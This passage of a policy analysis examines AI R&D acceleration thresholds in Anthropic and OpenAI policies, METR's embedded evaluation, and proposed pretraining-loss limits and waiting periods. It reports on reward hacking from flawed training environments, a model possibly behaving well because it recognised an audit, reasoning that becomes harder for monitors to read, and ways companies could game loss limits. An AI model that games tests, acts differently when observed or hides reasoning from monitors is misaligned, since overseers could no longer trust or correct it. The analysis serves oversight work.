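| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the improvement |
| Evidence | Observed or expected | Observed |
| What follows | Pursue published safety goals | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

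Only OpenAI's threshold requires a halt. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap if it reaches its threshold. Under an exception to its own rule, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection, but it must acknowledge this publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

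### Measuring progress from one model to the next

Neither company gives a formula, so Anterola and colleagues propose one that could fit both companies' thresholds. It could also fit Google DeepMind's, which refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" without giving a number. Anterola and colleagues set their threshold at progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of many benchmarks that keeps working as long as some of them remain hard.

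Let $C_n$ be the score of a company's $n$th frontier model and $t_n$ its release date. A model counts as frontier only if it beats all of the company's earlier ones. The rate of improvement since the model $k$ places earlier is

$$r_{n,k}=\frac{C_n-C_{n-k}}{t_n-t_{n-k}},$$

and the company crosses the threshold if

$$\frac{r_{n,k}}{r_0}\ge 5\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_n-t_{n-k}\ge 3\text{ months},$$

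where $r_0$ is the slope of the company's own scores over an earlier period.

The baseline period has to stay fixed. If the pace rose by 50% every year and each year were compared with the one before, the ratio would stay at 1.5, even though after four years progress would be about five times as fast as at the start.

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, with a score of 161. Claude Opus 4.6 was the previous frontier model, but it had come out only 61 days earlier, so they go back to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 on November 24, 2025. For the baseline they use Claude 3 Opus, at 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 138 and released 357 days later. The result is

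$$\frac{(161-145)/134\times 365}{(138-122)/357\times 365}=\frac{43.58}{16.36}=2.66,$$

well short of 5. Both gains happen to be 16 points, so the ratio is simply 357 days over 134.

A baseline drawn through two models depends heavily on which two. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Using that baseline raises Mythos Preview's ratio by a fifth.

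| Compared with | Gain | Points per year | Ratio at a baseline of 16.36 | Ratio at a baseline of 13.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points in 134 days | 43.58 | 2.66 | 3.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (under three months) | 9 points in 61 days | 53.85 | 3.29 | 3.96 |

None of these ratios reaches 5. The qualifying comparison would reach it only if the baseline were 8.7 points a year. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a graph, but an error of one point in each of the four scores would still leave the ratio of 2.66 between 2.1 and 3.4.

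Anthropic estimated the acceleration by fitting a trend with a bend in it. With the bend at Opus 4.5, progress accelerated by a factor of 1.86, and with the bend at Opus 4.6, by a factor of 4.28. Both estimates are below a threshold of 5, but only the second exceeds a threshold of 2.

The formula also uses release dates, which companies control. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 60 days, the ratio would have been 1.84. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders rarely know it.

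### Twelve extra months by two routes

If progress runs at $a$ times the baseline for $T$ months, the progress beyond what the baseline would have given is

$$(a-1)\,T$$

in months of normal progress. Double speed for a year gives $(2-1)\times 12=12$ extra months. Five times the speed for three months gives $(5-1)\times 3=12$. Anterola and colleagues prove this equivalence for capability that grows linearly and for capability that grows exponentially, taking "several months" to mean three and assuming that both companies' baselines are equal.

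By this measure, Mythos Preview was about three-fifths of the way to either threshold. It represented 357 days of normal progress in 134 days, a gain of 223 days.

The two rules can still give different verdicts because Anthropic's depends on the average pace over a year and OpenAI's on a burst.

| Pace over one year | Normal months of progress | Double for a year | Five times for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
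| 2 times throughout | 24 | Met | Not met |
| 4.9 times throughout | 59 | Met | Not met |
| 5 times for three months, then normal | 24 | Met | Met |
| 5 times for three months, then half the normal pace | 19.5 | Not met | Met |

Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold rule as a common minimum because it takes more advanced AI to trigger, so companies should find it easier to accept. But as the second row shows, a company could make nearly five years of progress every year without ever crossing the threshold. Adding a second trigger for the total extra progress would close this gap, and the formula already provides the data.

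Different baselines can widen the gap between the two companies' thresholds. If progress in 2024 was already 25% faster than the pace Anthropic uses for comparison, a fivefold acceleration by OpenAI's measure would be 6.25-fold by Anthropic's.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time evaluators at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

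The evaluators saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but they neither requested nor received access to them, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). They also learned when each model became available to most employees. That date is much more useful than a release date for measuring acceleration, because an unreleased model can already help build the next one.

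Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this qualification in its opening, which describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

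The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's threshold of 2. The interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

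Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

Unreleased models strengthen the case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9.

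METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors more important in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The 80% figure affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold if its rule compares the current pace with the pace expected today without AI. Suppose the pace is twice the historical rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the historical rate, so the ratio would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.67. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical rate for the ratio to reach 2. If the rule instead compares the current pace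 with the historical rate, a pace of twice that rate is enough.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the historical comparison and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Her post appeared on November 6, four days before Anthropic announced its own determination.

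Readers can't fully check METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators considered most informative, including forecasts for future models. METR was allowed to disclose where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

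Publishing the methods behind an acceleration could spread it, which is a serious reason for the redactions. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed that they made the work harder to check. An auditor bound by confidentiality, ideally chosen by somebody other than Anthropic, could check the figures without publishing them.

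### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In its August 2026 risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

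METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic then revised its share prospectus twice in two weeks. The dates and wording below come from Zinner.

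| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold but has not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
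| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible. Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models, whereas the system card covers only Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also says in the card that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing the company's research staff, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

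In an invented example, progress over the past six months ran at 1.9 times the baseline, and Anthropic forecasts 2.5 times for the next six. The average over the year is 2.2, so the company can expect to meet the twofold threshold even though progress was below 2 in the period that includes the latest model.

Using forecasts makes sense, because the research behind a model is finished by the time its benchmark scores arrive. But the trigger is only as reliable as the forecast. Mushkani's rules for city systems, which use a predicted hazard rate, have the same limitation. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

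### What Anthropic did next

The determination did not lead to a halt, and Anthropic's policy did not require one. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic said that it was still assessing the underlying data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page that it had crossed one of its most important safety thresholds.

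Anthropic has attached several goals to the threshold. It would record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for insider security threats from people or AI systems, under a plan called "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments that use adversarial tests and methods for examining a model's internal workings. It aims for its own testers to become better at finding ways round the safeguards than all participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

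These goals are for a developer that keeps working. Anthropic's more demanding recommendations apply to the whole industry, and it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise concludes from the original prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

In the amendment of November 2, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a further policy update to preserve human control, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026).

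### Late alarms

Both rules can trigger only after a lot of progress has occurred, unless the company relies on a forecast. In a year at double speed, a company makes 24 months of normal progress. At five times normal speed, it makes 15 months of normal progress in three months, and 30 in six months if that is what OpenAI means by "several months".

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their formula measures past progress. A model's gain over its predecessor came from research done before that model could help, so if it is a better researcher, the resulting speedup will appear only later. They regard this delay as a reason for every company to accept the rule as a minimum. That is reasonable for a shared minimum, but the delay is rather worrying in a halt rule, which might stop a company only after it has started using the model that speeds up the next round of research.

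Shortening the measurement period would make the alarm earlier but less reliable. If each score has a standard error of $\sigma$ points and the baseline is known exactly, the standard error of the progress ratio over $T$ years is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{r_0\,T}.$$

With an illustrative $\sigma$ of one point and a baseline of 16.36 points a year, the 95% margin is about 0.17 when the models are a year apart and 0.68 when they are three months apart. The larger margin is acceptable for a threshold of 5, but applying a threshold of 2 to three months of data would often lead to the wrong conclusion.

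Anthropic addresses the delay by counting expected progress. It has good reason to, since it admitted in the November 2 amendment that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Leading indicators could make the forecasts easier to check. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research. The share of work that AI leads, which was 26% at Anthropic in August, could be another indicator.

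### Companies judging themselves

Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold, and that earlier review shows how weak the evidence for such a decision can be. The review addressed a narrower question, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research outright, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers are consistent with a chance near zero or one near 50%.

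Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would help rule the capability in or out, and asked in one table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic then contacted them individually, and one never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but considered the evidence inadequate. It based its own view partly on public tests and months of experience with the model.

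METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research directions, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's doubling criterion covers this case.

Outside scrutiny has improved since that review. At the time, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which it didn't use. By November, Anthropic could only make redactions, and METR could say when it had done so. OpenAI's self-assessment has had less outside scrutiny. Its system card for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

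Self-assessment does not always favour the company. Anthropic declared its threshold met although most of the published estimates were slightly below 2. But the declaration did the company little harm, since no halt followed and investors may well welcome faster research. A company facing a compulsory halt would have a much stronger incentive to find that its ratio was just below 2.

### Terms that leave room for argument

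OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, specify how to recognise equivalent progress, or state how long "several months" is. At the rate in its example, four weeks per generation, three months would bring about three generations and six months would bring six or seven. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a given release was a generation, especially when a company improves a model in small steps.

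Anterola and colleagues replace these terms with numbers, which makes a verdict repeatable. The numbers still depend on which benchmarks enter the index, how much computing power each model may use during the tests, and what software surrounds it. Their calculation for Mythos Preview used Anthropic's scores, which use a different selection of benchmarks from the public ECI. Epoch AI found the slope of the index fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, but METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows that the choice of statistical method can matter a lot.

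Anthropic's clarification in April defined doubling but did not specify how to measure it. A company could fix the index, the baseline period and the statistical model before the next results arrive, as medical trials do when they register their analyses in advance. It could still publish alternative analyses, but it could not choose which one to rely on after seeing the results.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

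Anthropic's rule requires measuring progress, which is hard, and judging what caused it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that AI had made it practical to try far more ideas, because each had previously taken a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa.

Productivity figures don't settle the matter, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Cotra models this by giving researchers' labour and computing power for experiments equal weight in the discovery of better algorithms. An uplift of $u$ in labour then speeds up algorithmic progress by only $\sqrt{u}$. If algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally to capability, as in Anthropic's example, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress speeds up by

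$$\frac{1+\sqrt{u}}{2}.$$

If researchers worked twice as fast, AI progress would be 1.2 times as fast, rising to 1.5 times if they worked four times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would have to work nine times as fast. Cotra estimates that doubling takes a researcher speedup of 4 to 9 times at the start of an acceleration and perhaps 10 times after several months, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

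Estimates of the actual uplift vary widely. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is equally good, all of Kwa's models give an uplift above 2, though colleagues at METR dispute the assumptions. An uplift of 2 is far from enough to double progress.

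Staff estimates have been questioned before. When Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its employees about four times more productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI help was as valuable as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

Mythos Preview's jump in April may also have come from Anthropic training a larger kind of model, rather than from AI-led research. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only about 1 point above it. The progress formula ignores Opus 4.7 because it was not a frontier model, so the formula can't distinguish between a one-time gain from a larger model and a lasting change in the pace of research.

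Anterola and colleagues argue that it is not necessary to know what caused an acceleration before acting on it. Faster progress gives defenders less time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats, whether it comes from AI, hiring or computing power. This argument is persuasive for a rule that triggers extra precautions, and leaving out the cause removes the part of the test that a company could most easily dispute. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next, because AI can keep accelerating progress as each model helps build a better one, while the acceleration from a hiring spree ends when the hiring does.

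## Proposed common limits based on training loss

The progress ratios in company policies compare finished models, so they show an acceleration only after it has happened. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss, which they can measure while a model is still in training. Pretraining loss is a ratio metric that divides a model's total prediction error by the amount of text it had to predict. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that a limit on loss alone could stop a weaker model and let a stronger one through.

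### What the loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The second stage is reinforcement learning, and the pretraining loss does not reflect its effects.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the calculation. For each position in a test text, take the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all $N$ tokens:

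$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 80%, 10% and 25%. The four errors are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.15. Half of the total error comes from the token given 10%. If the model had given that token 20%, the loss would have been 0.98. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A model that gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5. GPT-4 uses roughly that many tokens, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

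Perplexity is $e^L$, or 3.2 in the example, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's graph shows $L$ itself, labeled log-perplexity.

That graph covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. If these are averages per token, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rose from 40% to 48%.

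Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return. It runs from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026, according to a Chinese account of the reply, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore don't mean that Claude predicts text better. Anthropic's curve has also become steeper, though not as much. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year up to February 2025 and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026.

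Even within one company, a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can change the loss per token by changing the denominator. The model in the example gave the whole passage a probability of 1%. If a new tokenizer split the passage into three tokens instead of four and that probability stayed the same, the loss per token would rise from 1.15 to 1.54. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the problem.

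### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mainly harness it. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". OpenAI published its own curve as a first step, although doing so shows competitors where the company stands.

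Loss suits this purpose because it summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has tested yet. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which Pachocki considers important because that stage may carry risks of its own. A developer could in principle watch the loss fall during a training run and stop at the limit, with almost no detection delay.

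Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is a much better guide to capability than training compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

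Setting the limits would be difficult. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is detached from evaluations people can act on, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model could carry out a cyberattack alone, for example. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, though it must be above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable.

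The pace of progress also affects how long each limit would last. If the limits were 0.03 apart on OpenAI's scale, a developer would have taken about 16 months to go from one to the next at the old rate. At the rate since February 2026, it would take ten weeks, which is very little time to reach a milestone in understanding AI.

### Nearly equal loss, very different abilities

Kaplan first objects that training loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table compares the loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using figures from 机器之心. The losses of the two companies' models are on different scales.

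| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

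From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models have nearly equal losses but score about 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic's August model has both a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5.

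These scores are Anthropic's. On Epoch AI's public index, o3 also scores higher than o1 (147.1 versus 142.7), but the gap is smaller.

These comparisons are slightly unfair to the proposal. OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o3, and such a version might well have beaten o3. Kaplan says the loss usually indicates the least a model can do but not the most, and a limit on it would still deny developers a stronger starting point for the second stage. Over longer periods, the two measures move together. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 15% and the score rose by 39 points.

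How much a limit would slow progress therefore depends on how far reinforcement learning can take existing pretrained models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think these models may already be good enough that further training could turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build even more capable systems despite the limit.

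### A number that is cheap to make worse

Companies usually want their models to look good on tests, but under a loss limit, a company close to the threshold would want its model to look worse at prediction. Kaplan's second objection is that making it look worse would cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss.

A small, crude change to a model's predictions can make it appear weaker than it is. Suppose OpenAI's November model moved 5% of its probability to a meaningless token in every prediction. Its loss would rise by $-\ln(0.95)$, or 0.051, from 0.732 to 0.783, making it appear weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761. A little further training would probably undo the change. In an extreme case given by Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability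 of zero.

An auditor would notice either trick. Kaplan is more concerned about ordinary engineering choices that happen to raise the loss. Developers normally make progressively smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and a company could change that schedule. It could add other training objectives or replace next-token prediction with a different method, such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps. It could also let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that these choices need not weaken the model after reinforcement learning.

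A general capability score is harder to lower. The company would have to make its product worse and lose customers, or deliberately misreport the results, which auditors have a better chance of catching.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model further to draw out any hidden ability. They expect auditors to catch the worst abuses but admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company may have an excellent technical reason for adopting a new training objective.

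### Effort moves to what the limit doesn't count

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned of a similar problem with laws that relied on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods.

An invented example shows the mechanism. A company has 100 units of computing power, and its model's capability is

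$$10\sqrt{P}+8\sqrt{R},$$

where $P$ goes to pretraining and $R$ to reinforcement learning. The best split is 61 units for pretraining and 39 for reinforcement learning, which gives a capability of 128. If a loss limit holds pretraining to 20 units, the company moves the rest to reinforcement learning and reaches 116. The limit has cut pretraining by two-thirds but capability by only 9%, and it has doubled the amount of reinforcement learning. If better algorithms later achieve the permitted loss with 5 units, the company can move another 15 and reach 123.

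The formula assumes that one kind of training can largely replace the other. If reinforcement learning worked well only on a strong pretrained model, the limit would reduce capability much more. A company might also get around the limit by doing ordinary next-token prediction in the second stage, where it wouldn't count.

Kaplan thinks this shift would make models less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. A mistake in an environment's rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing what people want. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

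Kaplan also compares four Claude models given the same later training. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested and may have behaved well for the audit. The comparison also doesn't test the main claim. That would require giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and auditing each copy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and such work could help settle the question.

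Allowing lower loss also carries a risk. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing any. Some of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had also become harder to read. Kaplan accepts this evidence but expects monitoring models to improve as well, and concludes that limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be more dangerous. Nobody has measured both risks on a common scale, so this conclusion is a judgement, and OpenAI could reasonably reach a different one.

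A broader metric would leave companies fewer unmeasured kinds of research to shift effort into. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research of any kind. In their illustration, the share is 66% without a limit and 20% with one. They argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Companies could still relabel their work, so Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that errs toward counting harmless work as capabilities research rather than missing work that speeds up AI. But a limit on the share allows more capabilities research as a company's computing power grows. A company with 3.3 times as much computing power could do as much capabilities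 research at 20% as it did before at 66%.

### Progress stored up behind a limit

A loss limit restricts the models a company trains but not its research. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that this unused progress (an "overhang") could leak, be stolen, or be put to use all at once. If OpenAI's researchers kept up their recent pace during a six-month halt, they would accumulate enough improvements to lower loss by 0.078, almost three times the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the November model.

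They still favour the proposal, even in a simple version that forbids training any model with a lower loss for the next few months. In their view, an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time did good. They would much prefer a version that also restricts research on pretraining algorithms.

### Kaplan's alternative and Amodei's waiting period

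On November 30, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had failed to name a concrete alternative to perplexity. Four days later, Kaplan suggested keeping the loss as an early warning and tracking three more things:

- general capability after all training, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the model's ability to evade monitoring, tested directly;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved.

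Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models. This combination closes the largest gap in the loss limit, since a company could no longer raise capability through reinforcement learning without the increase showing up in a measurement. But it also brings back the delay, because general capability and evasion have to be tested on a finished model. The four measurements can also conflict, so Kaplan's proposal needs a rule for when the loss has hardly changed but the capability score has jumped, as it did with o1.

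*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a speed limit that depends much less on measurement. Speed limits are one of its five principles for legislation, and are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people in the process. After training an internal model that could advance the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Evaluators could test the model in the meantime.

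A fixed wait is useful because it slows development only a little while progress is slow and much more as progress accelerates, without anyone having to measure the acceleration. Suppose the wait is 30 days and each model is needed to build the next. If a generation takes 120 days to build, the wait reduces the pace from about 3.0 generations a year to 2.4. If AI shortens the building time to 10 days, the wait reduces the pace from 36 generations a year to 9. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller. Larsen and colleagues add that such delays create an overhang, a capable model that its developer isn't yet using.

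The main published criticism is of the assumption behind Amodei's plan, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a waiting period won't help much, because it is only as useful as the tests evaluators can run before it ends. Amodei considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but Anthropic has voluntarily delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

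### Missing thresholds and restart conditions

None of the three proposals is a complete halt rule yet. The table lists the parts of each, as Larsen and colleagues, Faisal, and 机器之心 describe them.

| | Common loss limits | Combined measurements | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Pretraining loss and "other measurements" | Loss, general capability, evasion of monitoring, and AI's effect on research | Days since the end of training |
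| Threshold | No value given | No values given | A set number of days, not specified |
| Action | Don't cross the limit | None of its own; could be combined with the waiting period | Don't use the new model for AI research |
| Verifier | None named | Embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators, a separate principle in the same essay |
| Restart condition | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, not specified | None given | The period ends |

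The missing loss threshold is the easiest gap to fill. Companies could start from their present loss levels, as in the simple version that Larsen and colleagues analyse, and a third party could build a shared test set. The limit would also give companies a reason to keep that test set out of their training data, because a model that had memorised it would have a lower loss and reach the limit sooner.

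The milestone is harder to define than the limit, and it matters more because it determines how long a halt lasts. A company with a model waiting could interpret "understanding" very loosely. A usable milestone might require a monitor to catch a stated share of harmful actions planted by auditors, at a stated false-alarm rate, on a model as capable as the next one is likely to be. Companies would have to agree on those numbers before any of them reached the limit.

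The waiting period has the opposite problem, since it ends even if the tests go badly. It could work as a halt rule only if Amodei specified which results extend the wait and who decides. The rule would also need a criterion for which models can advance the frontier, or a company could avoid the wait by classifying a new model as a minor update.

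## Laws and company policies that say when an AI system must stop

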